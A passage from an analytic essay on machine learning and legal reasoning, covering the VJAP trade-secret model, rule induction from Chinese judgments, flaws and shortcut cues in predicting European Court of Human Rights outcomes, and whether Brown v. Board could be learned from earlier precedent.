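2. It compares the two sides on each disputed legal issue. If *P* is the sum of the weights for the plaintiff and *D* the sum for the defendant, its confidence in the plaintiff's argument is *P*/(*P* + *D*). On secrecy, the plaintiff has four effects and the defendant three. If every weight were 0.5, the confidence would be 2.0/3.5, or 0.57. If the three disclosure weights were 0.9, it would fall to 0.43.
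3. It tries trade-offs between issues. A very valuable product may justify a lower standard of proof on secrecy, for example.
4. It looks for precedents in which the same side won with the same trade-off, and adjusts its confidence for similarities and differences.
5. It combines the issues. Where the plaintiff must prove several things, the weakest sets the confidence, and where one of several is enough, the strongest does. VJAP predicts a win for the plaintiff if the final figure is above 0.5.

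People wrote all five steps, and the program learns only the 55 weights. Its only feedback is who won each case. It starts with random weights and predicts the training cases. Over 300 rounds it tries other weights, generally keeping a change if at least as many predictions are correct. It sometimes accepts a worse set so that the search doesn't get stuck.

Grabmair used the 121 cases that had at least one factor favoring each side. The plaintiff won 74 of them. In one experiment he predicted the outcome of each case after training on the other 120, and in another he trained on four fifths of the cases and predicted the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

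| Method | Trained on the other 120 | Trained on four fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the plaintiff | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| VJAP, citing only earlier precedents | 84.3 | 82.1 |
| VJAP, citing any precedent | 79.3 | 77.9 |
| VJAP, citing no precedent | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| Adding up the value effects, without legal rules or precedents | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Decision tree | 77.7 | 83.5 |

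VJAP clearly beat the crude guess, but naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that treats each factor as separate evidence, did as well or slightly better without any values. Grabmair warns that his comparison of accuracy "was not statistically rigorous". The collection was small, and its creators had picked cases to cover a range of issues rather than at random. In the first experiment, the best version of VJAP got 102 of the 121 cases right, only five more than simple addition, and Grabmair had used nine of the 121 to develop the program. The rule about earlier precedents limited only what VJAP could cite. Its weights still came partly from later cases, so even the best version drew on information that a lawyer forecasting the decision at the time would not have had.

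The score fell from 79 to 71 per cent without precedents, which Grabmair takes as a sign that following precedent works like a fifth value. This is doubtful, because simple addition uses no precedents and still scored 80 per cent. The drop may show only that this set of arguments works badly when one part is missing.

### What the weights reveal about values

VJAP did learn something from the data. Grabmair compared the weights from the 121 training runs, each of which left out one case. A plaintiff's failure to take any security measures consistently received a high weight as a waiver of its property interest. By contrast, the weight of a noncompetition agreement as protection for confidentiality was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so the cases evidently did little to determine it. The search may have added to the spread, since it started from random values and tried only about four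 new ones per weight.

VJAP's formula also creates an underdetermination problem that more cases would not solve. When VJAP compares two sides, it first adds up each fact's effects on all the values. Suppose security measures count 0.7 for property and 0.1 for confidentiality. Swapping the two numbers leaves the total at 0.8, so the comparison comes out the same. Outcomes can therefore help to show how much security measures matter, but not whether they matter for the sake of property or confidentiality. Grabmair's division of the effects among four values shapes the arguments that VJAP writes, while its predictions depend on the totals.

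Nor did VJAP learn how much confidentiality matters in general compared with, say, fair competition. The legal theorist Robert Alexy, whose work influenced Grabmair, expresses the balance between two principles as

(*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂),

where *I* is how seriously a decision would interfere with the principle, *W* is the principle's abstract weight and *R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions. An early version of VJAP had an abstract weight for each value. Grabmair removed these weights because they made no noticeable difference to the predictions.

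The list of factors also limits how accurate a model can be. Three of the cases in his data, Dravo, Revcor and Speciner, have the same three factors: the plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations, a competitor could have worked it out from the product, and the two products were identical. The plaintiff won the first two and lost the third. A model that uses only the factors must get at least one of these cases wrong, whatever its weights. The court in Speciner may have relied on a fact that isn't on the list, applied a different state's law or made a mistake. The experts may also have marked one of the cases wrongly.

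VJAP gives reasons better than most predictors do, because it can print its arguments in English. In one case it printed an argument that a unique product should lower the standard of proof on secrecy, with a supporting precedent and the defendant's grounds for distinguishing that precedent. A lawyer can check an argument like this, which is connected to the calculation behind the prediction. But Grabmair did not compare the arguments with the courts' opinions, and he expected that they would not match well.

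So people chose the factors, the values and the links between them, and the numbers for those links came from the cases. Other values could have been chosen. Bench-Capon explained the wild-animal cases with three purposes, whereas Benzmüller and colleagues use a scheme that Lomfeld drew from legislation, cases and textbooks, with eight legal principles grouped under freedom, utility, security and equality. Grabmair calls his own four values plausible but does not claim that they are the correct ones. Having people choose the factors and values is a defensible way to build a program, since lawyers also learn what counts as a relevant fact before they weigh anything. But the experiment could not have discovered a value that its designer had left out.

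### Rules from groups of Chinese judgments

Language models might remove this dependence, because they can read the judgments directly and state what they find in words. *Legal Rule Induction* (Fan, Zheng et al., 2025) tested this on Chinese law. A model received five to ten judgments and had to write down the rules they shared. Each rule needed a condition, a legal consequence, and a type of conduct that the law permits, forbids or requires.

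The researchers collected more than nine million civil and criminal cases and grouped those that cited the same articles of law. They then removed the citations so that a model could not look up the statute. There were two kinds of rules to find. Explicit rules come from the cited articles and apply to every case in the group. Implicit rules do not appear in any article, reflect judicial practice or social norms, and apply to more than half of the cases.

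DeepSeek-R1, a language model, wrote the rules for the 4,552 groups in the training data. For the final test, legal researchers wrote 711 explicit and 421 implicit rules for 216 other groups. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether a tested model's rules matched the researchers' rules. In the table, recall is the percentage of the researchers' rules that a model found, and precision is the percentage of the model's rules that were correct. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is overall precision and *R* is overall recall.

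| Model | Recall, explicit | Recall, implicit | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.56 | 27.79 | 71.81 | 55.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.68 | 42.99 | 70.92 | 66.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with repeated checking | 84.81 | 64.77 | 56.99 | 64.73 |
| Ministral-8B before training | 48.66 | 21.38 | 44.81 | 41.43 |
| Ministral-8B after training | 83.31 | 58.00 | 72.47 | 73.18 |

Every model found a larger share of the explicit rules than of the implicit ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the explicit rules were easier to find because they applied to every case in the group and because the models already knew some Chinese law. When models repeatedly tested their rules against the cases and looked for others, they found more implicit rules but also produced more wrong ones. The large models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

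After training, Ministral-8B, a small model with eight billion parameters, found more than half of the implicit rules, up from about a fifth, and its precision also rose. It overtook DeepSeek-R1, which scored 63.18 on F1 and whose rules it had trained on. People wrote the test rules, so this is more than a small model copying a large one. But DeepSeek-R1 had the statutes when it wrote the explicit training rules and did not have them in the test. Ministral-8B may have become better at generalising from cases, or it may have learned what sort of rule the researchers were looking for. A test on another country's judgments, with rules in a different format, would help to separate these explanations.

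The study removes the need for a fixed list of factors and values, so a model could in principle identify malice as relevant without anyone having suggested it. But the method still depends on human choices. Judges chose the citations that determine which cases belong together, and the researchers chose the three-part format, the majority threshold and the definition of an implicit rule.

That definition is the most questionable part. The paper's example is that Chinese courts often sentence men more harshly than women for comparable crimes, although no statute requires it. Hart's observer at the traffic lights could record such a pattern too, but judges probably do not accept a defendant's sex as a reason for a longer sentence. The researchers warn that their models may reproduce or amplify historical biases.

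Fan and colleagues did not test whether the rules help to predict new judgments. They also excluded defeasible rules, which give way to stronger reasons, and the wild-animal cases depend on such rules. A model might learn from similar groups of cases that hunters own what they catch and that the law protects a person's trade. But the three-part format cannot express the question the court had to decide in Keeble, which was whether the duck hunter's trade and his ownership of the pond together outweighed his not having caught the ducks.

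## Predicting judgments of the European Court of Human Rights

Experts had marked the factors in the trade-secret cases by hand before any program processed them. Most research on outcome prediction instead trains a program directly on the text of each case. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers that claim to predict court decisions. At least 27 of them use cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

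### What the Court decides and publishes

The Court was set up in 1959 and rules on complaints that a state has breached particular articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. For example, Article 3 forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, Article 6 guarantees a fair trial, and Article 8 protects private and family life. Almost all complaints come from individuals, who must first have tried every effective remedy in their own country, so national judges have usually already heard and rejected the complaint.

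Some of these articles leave a great deal to the judges' discretion. Article 10, for example, protects freedom of expression but lets states restrict it by law when "necessary in a democratic society" for aims such as public safety or protecting other people's reputations. To apply this standard, a court has to weigh values against each other.

Researchers chose this Court mainly for practical reasons. It publishes its judgments in an online database, HUDOC, and each judgment follows the same order: the procedure, the facts, the legal arguments and the outcome. A program can remove the outcome from the text and use it as the label, either "violation" or "no violation".

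### The first studies

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, collected 584 cases under Articles 3, 6 and 8. The court had found a violation in half of them. They counted the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases for each article and grouped those that tend to appear in the same cases into 30 topics. A support vector machine, a program that gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up, then classified each case as a violation or not. It was trained on nine tenths of the cases and tested on the remaining tenth, ten times over. The best version used the topics and the part of the judgment describing the circumstances of the case, and classified 79 per cent of cases correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing.

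The program predicted 76 per cent of outcomes correctly from the circumstances alone, but only 62 per cent from the section with the legal arguments. Aletras and colleagues saw some support here for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. They added many caveats, but a better reason for doubt is that, by their own figures, the legal section was missing from 360 of the 584 cases. They say the Court had declared these cases inadmissible, which counted as finding no violation. But only 292 cases had no violation, so at least 68 of the cases without a legal section must have ended in a violation. Whatever the reason for the missing sections, the low score is weak evidence about the role of legal reasons, because in most cases the program had no legal section to read.

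Some of the topics matched known trends in the Court's decisions. Words about overcrowded prisons counted towards a violation of Article 3, and words about long sentences counted against one. But a topic containing "bullet", "killing" and "gendarmerie" also counted against a violation. When someone has died, the Court concentrates on Article 2, the right to life, and rarely examines Article 3 separately. The label "no violation" is technically correct in these cases, but someone who read the topic's weight as a norm would wrongly conclude that shooting people is less inhuman than keeping them in overcrowded cells.

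According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), other researchers later objected to the small sample and got lower accuracy when they applied similar methods to more cases. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) reports that some of the Court's arguments referring to the outcome remained in the texts given to the program. An earlier study by Medvedeva's group corrected this and reached an average accuracy of 75 per cent across nine articles of the Convention. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) points out that Aletras and colleagues also split their cases at random instead of by date, so the program could be trained on a judgment from 2015 and then "predict" one from 2010.

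Ilias Chalkidis, Ion Androutsopoulos and Nikolaos Aletras moved to neural networks, using about 11,500 cases, in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (2019). Their best model for predicting whether there was a violation was a version of BERT, an early language model, adapted to long documents. It scored 0.82 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "violation" and "no violation", on which a program that always gives the same answer does badly.

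### Facts written with the result in view

All these studies used facts taken from the judgment, which lawyers don't have before the case is decided. Medvedeva and colleagues therefore distinguish between classifying judgments, which uses text written after the decision, and forecasting them, which uses text that existed before it.

The Court publishes some text that is suitable for forecasting because it often appears years before the judgment. When the Court doesn't dismiss an application straight away, it may send the government a summary of the applicant's account with questions, known as a "communicated case". In one Hungarian case, it asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment.

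Medvedeva and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on the same cases twice, once with the facts from the final judgment and once with the communicated document. They tested the models on judgments from a later year than any in the training data. The table gives macro-F1 for the support vector machine (SVM) and for the version of BERT that Chalkidis and his co-authors used.

| Year of judgment | SVM, final facts | SVM, earlier document | BERT, final facts | BERT, earlier document |
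|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Up to 2019, both models did much worse at forecasting than at classification. BERT also lost nearly all its advantage over the simpler program, so that advantage had come mostly from the later text. In 2020 the classification scores fell sharply, and Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain why.

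The final facts are slightly longer, but cutting them to the length of the earlier document made little difference to the SVM's performance. Medvedeva and colleagues conclude that the ruling affects how the facts are worded. They also mention a difference in content, whose effect their experiment can't fully separate from that of wording. The earlier document contains only the applicant's side, whereas the final version also draws on the government's reply and the Court's own investigation. A forecaster working from the earlier document lacks that information even if the Court words its facts neutrally.

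Aletras and colleagues had anticipated the objection about wording, arguing that the Court mostly relies on facts established by national courts, that it has to appear impartial, and that the parties seldom dispute the facts. Medvedeva and McBride answer that facts emerge during litigation, as each side revises its account in response to the other and witnesses change their evidence. Even when nobody disputes the facts, the court has selected them.

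A survey of 171 papers found that only 12 used data suitable for predicting decisions. Reported scores for the European Court of Human Rights reach 98 per cent, but among the suitable studies that used text from any court, only one exceeded 70 per cent accuracy.

### Cues in the text

In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined what the models relied on. Court staff draft the facts section as a case proceeds and finalise it only after the Court has decided. The team compared the two classes in the 2019 training data with the help of one of its members, Oana Ichim, an expert on the Court's law.

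| Training cases | Violation | Non-violation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Contain the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |

Nearly three quarters of the "non-violations" were inadmissible applications. An application may be inadmissible because it arrived too late or because the applicant did not try the national courts first. The Court does not examine the merits of inadmissible applications, so the label "non-violation" doesn't mean that the state behaved lawfully.

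The other differences mostly follow from this one. In almost every inadmissible case, the facts open with a stock sentence that gives the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In admissible cases, this information is in the section on procedure, which the dataset leaves out. A case that contains the word "represented" is therefore probably inadmissible. One sentence in the paper links the word to violations, but the counts show the reverse. The section on procedure also takes the first few paragraph numbers, so the facts of an admissible case start at a higher number. Inadmissible cases are shorter because the Court needs fewer facts to dismiss them.

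These cues could account for most of the reported success. A program that labelled a case "non-violation" whenever it contained the word "represented", and "violation" otherwise, would get about 75 per cent of the training cases right. One that recognised inadmissible cases and labelled everything else "violation" would get 87 per cent right without using any information about human rights. The ordinary neural model in this study had a macro-F1 of 0.81 on its test cases. Those cases may contain a different mix, but a model can reach a score at that level without applying the Convention.

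Two experiments confirmed that the models used the cues. When the researchers inserted "represented" into the facts of a case that had ended in a violation, the predicted label flipped. When they removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the ordinary model's score fell from 0.81 to 0.51. A model trained without the numbers scored 0.83, so the rest of the text was enough to predict the outcomes at least as well. As with the welfare benefit, an ordinary test could not have exposed the shortcut.

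The stock sentence may also have inflated the score of 0.92 for judgments from 2019. Medvedeva and colleagues also counted some inadmissible cases as non-violations, and their version of BERT used only the first eight facts of each case, where details about the applicant usually appear. The stock sentence could also help explain the drop in 2020, when the same model identified only 38 per cent of the violations and classified the rest as non-violations. A model that relied on this sentence would make such errors if judgments with violations had started to name the applicant's lawyer in the facts section. Medvedeva and colleagues found no change in the format, so this is only a guess, but counting the word "represented" in the judgments from 2020 would test it.

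The respondent state is a more debatable cue. Some governments face certain complaints, and lose, more often than others. Santosh and colleagues treat the state's identity as a distraction, because no judge should find a violation merely because the case is against a particular government. Medvedeva and colleagues leave it in, since some countries are notorious for violating particular rights and the judges know which country is involved. A lawyer who wants a forecast should use the country, but a researcher who wants to recover the rule should leave it out, because the Convention imposes the same duties on every state that has joined.

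### Training a model to ignore the cues

Santosh and colleagues removed the paragraph numbers and then dealt with the other cues in two steps. First they trained small decision trees, which classify a case by checking whether it contains certain words. They took out the words the trees had used, trained new trees on what was left, and repeated this several times. The expert then sorted the words they had taken out. For the question of whether there was any violation, she marked "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph" as irrelevant.

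The expert counted a word as relevant if it could enter legal reasoning on its own. She rejected "religious" because cases on religious freedom depend on criteria such as tolerance and pluralism, and because religion can also come up under other articles. The words rejected for a different task include "arrested" and "detained", which is harder to defend because whether somebody was detained matters a lot to the right to liberty. Santosh and colleagues accept that another expert might classify some words differently.

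The second step was adversarial training, in which parts of a model work against each other. One part, *F*, turns the text *x* into a list of numbers. A classifier, *C*, uses the numbers to predict the outcome *y*. For each cue *k*, another part, *D*ₖ, tries to work out the cue's value *y*ₖ from the same numbers, for example which state the case is against. If *L* measures error, then *F* and *C* train to minimise

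*L*(*C*(*F*(*x*)), *y*) − Σₖ λₖ *L*(*D*ₖ(*F*(*x*)), *y*ₖ),

while each *D*ₖ trains to minimise its own error. The minus sign rewards *F* for producing numbers from which the outcome is easy to predict and the cue is hard to recover. The setting λₖ determines how much weight the second aim gets. If the training works, the classifier cannot use the country or the word "represented", because the numbers it receives no longer contain them.

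To test whether the model then relied on the right parts of each case, the researchers compared the paragraphs that most influenced its prediction with those an expert had marked as important. They calculated how much each word contributed to the prediction and ranked the paragraphs accordingly. If the expert had marked six paragraphs, for example, they took the model's top six and counted how many matched. The table gives the average overlap on test cases, in per cent.

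| Task | Random choice | Ordinary model | No paragraph numbers | All cues treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there any violation? | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Which articles did the applicant invoke? | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Which articles did the state violate? | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| Which of the invoked articles did it violate? | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

The ordinary model hardly beat random choice on the first task, although its predictions were right most of the time. Treating all the cues raised the overlap by 3.5 to 6 percentage points, but more than half of the model's top paragraphs were still ones the expert had not marked. The score for predicting whether there was a violation barely changed, from 81.2 to 81.5. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the model had replaced the treated cues at least partly with others they had not found, and not only with legally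 relevant text.

The comparison has limits too. The test for the first task used 25 cases, and the expert who marked their paragraphs had also chosen the words to suppress. The other three tasks used 50 cases that an earlier study had marked. We also don't know how well a second expert would have done on this measure. T.Y.S.S. and colleagues mention an experiment in which people did about as well as chance at classifying verdicts on the right to a fair trial, whether or not they knew the field. If people can't tell the outcome from the facts and a program can, the program may be responding to something other than the legal merits.

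The last three tasks use a newer dataset that contains only admissible cases, which removes the stock sentence but leaves another shortcut. When an applicant in these data invoked the right to a fair trial, the Court found a violation of it 85 per cent of the time. For the ban on discrimination in Article 14, the figure was 31 per cent. A model can therefore do well by recognising the article and predicting the usual outcome. Santosh and colleagues added a stricter score that counts a case as a negative only if the applicant invoked the article and the Court found no violation of it. On the last task, the ordinary model's macro-F1 fell from 68 to 59 under this score. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) likewise found that models have much room for improvement on claims that the Court rejects, which matter for recovering a rule because they show the limits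 of a right.

### Disputes that never become data

Better text processing can't make up for missing cases. According to Aletras and colleagues, single judges rejected about 78,700 applications in 2015, and panels of judges rejected another 5,000. The Court delivered 891 judgments on the merits that year. A single judge's decision is final and needs no reasons, and most of these rejections never appear in HUDOC. The 2,608 inadmissible cases in the training data are therefore unusual in having been published.

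The American scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the best-known account of such selection effects in 1984. If both parties expect the same result, they have good reason to settle and avoid the cost of a trial. Disputes that reach judgment tend to be those close to the legal dividing line, where each side thinks it can win. In the simplest version of their model, in which both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs win about half of the cases that go to trial wherever that line falls, so we can't infer from the proportion of wins how generous the law is.

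The European Court doesn't fit the simple version, because its own judges do much of the selecting. They screen out weak complaints, which helps explain why applicants win so many of the rest. But the general point still applies, and Aletras and colleagues raised it as a caveat to their own result. They suggested that facts may seem to matter more than legal arguments at this Court because the cases that get so far are mostly ones that the legal rules don't settle.

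An invented example shows how case selection can make a norm appear reversed. Suppose 1,000 prisoners complain about their treatment, 500 from cramped cells and 500 from roomy ones. If the Court examined every complaint in full, it would find a violation in 400 of the cramped cases and, for other reasons such as a lack of medical care, in 50 of the roomy ones. But single judges dismiss 430 hopeless complaints from roomy cells, and governments settle 250 of the cramped cases because they expect to lose.

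| | Complaints | Violations on full examination | Judgments | Violations in the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped cell | 500 | 400 (80%) | 250 | 150 (60%) |
| Roomy cell | 500 | 50 (10%) | 70 | 50 (71%) |

A cramped cell makes a violation eight times as likely. But in the 320 judgments, violations are more common in the roomy cells, because a complaint from a roomy cell only gets through if something else is badly wrong. A model given only the type of cell would therefore learn that extra space makes a violation slightly more likely. Held-back judgments would show the same pattern, because they passed through the same filters. The model would predict a violation every time and be right in 200 of the 320 judgments, or 62.5 per cent. It would be right in only 450 of 1,000 new complaints if it were used to sort them.

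A model that also had information about the medical care could avoid this mistake. But to avoid all such mistakes, it would need every fact that influenced the filters, and the data usually omit the reasons for a settlement or a single judge's rejection. Researchers add another filter when they balance the classes. Aletras and colleagues discarded cases at random from the larger class, and Medvedeva and colleagues removed the oldest violations from their training data. Balancing prevents a model from simply predicting the more common outcome, but it also changes how often each kind of case appears.

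### GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression

The models described so far produce only a label. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 on recent cases about Article 10 and asked it for reasons as well as a decision. The Court resolves such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether the interference had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

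The model worked under three conditions. In the first it received no guidance on how to reason. In the second it received a step-by-step method written by a legal expert, and in the third it had to derive a method from the Court's official guide to Article 10. Three senior law students trained in the Court's case law rated the answers for 22 cases under an expert's supervision. They saw the Court's reasoning next to two of the model's three answers. They gave each step up to five points for comprehensiveness, or zero if it was missing, and also rated how concise the whole answer was.

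| Condition | Correct decisions | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 18 of 22 | 0.82 | 3.95 | 3.87 |
| Expert's method | 17 of 22 | 0.77 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Court's guide | 17 of 22 | 0.77 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Always "violation" | 17 of 22 | 0.77 | n/a | n/a |

The expert's method improved the ratings but not the decisions. Answers that reached the right result were, on average, hardly more comprehensive than those that reached the wrong one (4.27 versus 4.20). Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor substitute for judging the reasoning. They also found that the model tended to predict a violation.

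Twenty-two cases are too few to measure GPT-5.4's accuracy precisely or to show whether it can do better than always answering "violation". In its best condition, the model got 18 cases right, one more than that strategy would. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this result runs from about 61 to 93 per cent, so the model could be a mediocre forecaster or an excellent one. Only the five cases that ended without a violation could show whether it recognises a justified restriction on speech.

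The ratings are stronger evidence because all three students ranked the conditions in the same order. But the expert's method had the model carry out the four steps that the students then scored, so it was bound to raise the scores somewhat. The students usually came within a point of each other on the five-point scale, but because nearly all their scores were high, their agreement was only slightly better than chance. Three other language models rated the same answers. They agreed with each other more than the students did but only weakly with the students, so on this evidence they can't replace human raters.

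The conditions also favoured the model in some ways. It received the facts as the judgment presents them, written with hindsight, and a list of the precedents that the Court had cited. About half of the cases could have been in its training data. But it didn't receive the parties' arguments, which sometimes settle a point. In Tergek v Türkiye, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that the interference had a legal basis partly because nobody disputed it, which was information the model didn't have.

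It also handled other parts of the same case poorly. With the expert's method, it wrote that a Turkish court's ruling "strongly supports" a finding that the interference was unlawful, although Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned that ruling. An unlawful interference violates Article 10, so the model should have either found a violation and stopped there or rejected the point, but it did neither and went on to the next step. Its stated reason had no effect on the rest of the argument, which suggests that the model may fail the fourth test, which requires the reasons to govern the answer. This is hard to check properly with GPT-5.4 because OpenAI does not disclose the reasoning that the model generates before it answers.

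The model also missed the practical point that decided the case. The Court accepted that photocopies could carry hidden messages into a prison and that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of them, whereas officially published books do not pose the same problem. Raina and colleagues suggest that the Court was using tacit knowledge of how to run a secure prison. But the judges wrote this reason down, so a later model could learn it from the judgment. Thinking of such a reason before a court has stated it is harder, and one case is too few to tell whether GPT-5.4 can do that.

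## School segregation and precedents that courts later rejected

Precedents are a poor guide when a later court decides that they were wrong. The best-known example is Brown v. Board of Education (1954), in which the United States Supreme Court held unanimously that states could not segregate public schools by race. In *Brown versus Board of Education*, Horwitz (2016) calls the decision perhaps the Court's most important judgment.

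One objection to learning legal values from data is that a system trained on the law before 1954 would have upheld segregation. This is probably true if the system learned only from outcomes, but much less clear if it also learned from judges' reasons, or from the arguments about race and equality that people had been publishing for a century.

### The record before 1954

The leading precedent was Plessy v. Ferguson (1896). Louisiana required railways to provide "equal but separate" carriages for white and Black passengers, and Homer Plessy deliberately broke the law by sitting in a whites-only carriage. Seven justices upheld the law, writing that a legislature could consider the people's customs and traditions, and that if Black citizens saw the law as a badge of inferiority, that was only their own interpretation.

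Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter in Plessy v. Ferguson (1896), wrote that "our Constitution is color-blind" and that everyone knew the law was meant to keep Black people out of white railway carriages. But Harlan did not apply this principle consistently. In the same dissent he described the Chinese as a race so different that the United States did not let them become citizens. Three years later he wrote the Court's unanimous opinion in Cumming, which allowed a Georgia county to close its high school for Black children while still funding one for white girls.

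| Case | What the state or county did | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plessy (1896) | Required separate railway carriages | state |
| Cumming (1899) | Closed the Black high school and kept a white one | county |
| Gong Lum (1927) | Sent a Chinese American girl to a school for Black children | state |
| Gaines (1938) | Refused a Black applicant to its law school and offered to pay his fees in another state | applicant |
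| Sweatt (1950) | Set up a separate law school for Black students | applicant |
| McLaurin (1950) | Admitted a Black graduate student but made him sit apart | student |

Brown combined four cases that lower courts had already decided, so we know how other judges applied this record. In Kansas, South Carolina and Virginia, federal courts followed the "separate but equal" doctrine and refused to end segregation. The Kansas court did so even though it found that segregation harmed Black children. The Delaware courts also accepted the doctrine but let the children into the white schools because those schools were better. A system that predicted a ruling for segregation every time would have been right about three of the four states. The lower courts had to follow Plessy, which the Supreme Court was free to abandon.

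### What the outcomes and the reasons supported

The next table lists some rules that a program could infer from only the facts and outcomes of the six Supreme Court cases. It also shows how many of the cases each rule fits and what each implies for Topeka, the Kansas city in Brown. Both sides there accepted that the school buildings were about equal.

| Possible rule | Cases it fits | Segregation in Topeka |
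|---|---|---|
| States may always separate people by race | 3 of 6 | lawful |
| States may do so if the physical facilities are equal | 4 of 6 | lawful |
| States may do so except in graduate education | 6 of 6 | lawful |
| States could do so until 1927 but not from 1938 on | 6 of 6 | unlawful |
| States may not do so in education | 4 of 6 | unlawful |
| States may never do so | 3 of 6 | unlawful |

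Two rules fit every case but disagree about Brown, just as two pension ages fit the data in the welfare benefit example. Adding more outcomes would have favoured segregation, though. According to Bunk's *Brown at 70*, an essay on a history website, very few judges before 1954 had ruled that racial segregation violated the Constitution, and eminent jurists such as Holmes and Louis Brandeis had accepted it. A program trained on the rulings of all American courts up to then would probably have learned that separate schools are lawful for children but not for graduate students.

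The Court's reasons were more favourable to the children. In Sweatt, the new law school had about a quarter as many books as the University of Texas, but the Court gave more weight to things nobody could count, such as a school's reputation and the influence of its alumni. It also noted that the new school cut its students off from 85 per cent of the state's population, including most of the lawyers and judges they would deal with. McLaurin had the same teachers and library as everyone else, so he could complain only about the separation itself. The Court held that sitting apart made it harder for him to study, exchange views with other students and learn his profession. These reasons don't depend much on a student's age, and in Brown the Court wrote that they apply "with added force" to children.

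A dataset that records only who won leaves out these reasons, along with Harlan's dissent. Even the full opinions did not settle whether school segregation was constitutional. The Court in Sweatt expressly declined to reconsider Plessy, and a careful reader in 1953 could have concluded that states only had to improve their Black schools. Justice Robert Jackson, who joined the opinion in Brown, wrote in an unpublished draft that he could not find support for the result in the usual sources of constitutional interpretation.

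### Dworkin on fit and justification

Under Dworkin's theory, Plessy could have been wrong even before the Court rejected it. He held that a principle belongs to the law if it is part of the interpretation that best fits and justifies the legal record. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, would find that interpretation. Hercules lists possible interpretations and discards those that conflict with most of the important precedents. From the rest, he chooses the one that shows the community's institutions and decisions in the best moral light. This interpretation does not have to fit every case, and the decisions it doesn't fit count as mistakes.

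A simplified version in symbols gives each interpretation *h* a score for fit,

*F*(*h*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ [*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ],

where *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the facts and outcome of case *i*, *w*ᵢ is the importance of the case, and the bracket equals 1 if the interpretation gives the right outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Among the interpretations with *F*(*h*) above some threshold *t*, Hercules chooses the one with the highest *J*(*h*), its moral justification.

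A program can estimate *F* from data once somebody has chosen the weights and the threshold. Because of the is-ought gap, it can't calculate *J* from outcomes without a premise about what is just. Plessy is a mistake if the premise is that a state must not mark some of its citizens as inferior, but Sweatt and McLaurin look more like the mistakes if it is that a state should preserve established customs.

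Caputo points out that Dworkin's idea of fit is also more demanding than the statistical one, because an interpretation has to state a principle of justice even to pass the first stage. This counts against both rules that fit all six cases. It is hard to think of a principle that lets a state separate children but not law students, and the rule with dates only describes a trend. The next best rules, one requiring equal facilities and the other forbidding separation in education, fit four cases each. Choosing between them means asking whether it is just to separate children by race when the facilities are equal.

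For Dworkin, the answer depends partly on the judge's own sense of justice and partly on fairness to the views of the political community. The two conflicted in 1954, when seventeen states still required segregated schools. Dworkin thought majority opinion should count for less, or not at all, when serious constitutional rights are at stake. This view is plausible, but it adds another moral premise.

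The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work Caputo also discusses, doubts that judges need such general theories. He thinks they reason by analogy from particular cases and agree on narrow principles without agreeing on the values behind them. On this view, a judge could reason from McLaurin's separate seat to a child's separate school without a theory of equality. But she would have to decide that the similarity between the two cases matters more than the difference in the students' ages. Sunstein concedes that analogies depend on criteria of relevance that analogy alone can't provide.

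### An experiment with the oral argument

One experiment with language models did use Brown. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, had a model reduce the oral argument to 22 claims by Robert Carter, who represented the Black families, and Paul Wilson, who represented Kansas. Another model, o1-mini, rated how consistent related claims were with each other. A separate program then divided the claims into two groups, *U* and the rest, so as to maximise

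coherence = −Σ *A*ᵤᵥ,

where *A*ᵤᵥ is the consistency of claims *u* and *v*, from −1 to 1, and the sum covers only pairs that the division splits up. Separating two claims that conflict therefore raises the score.

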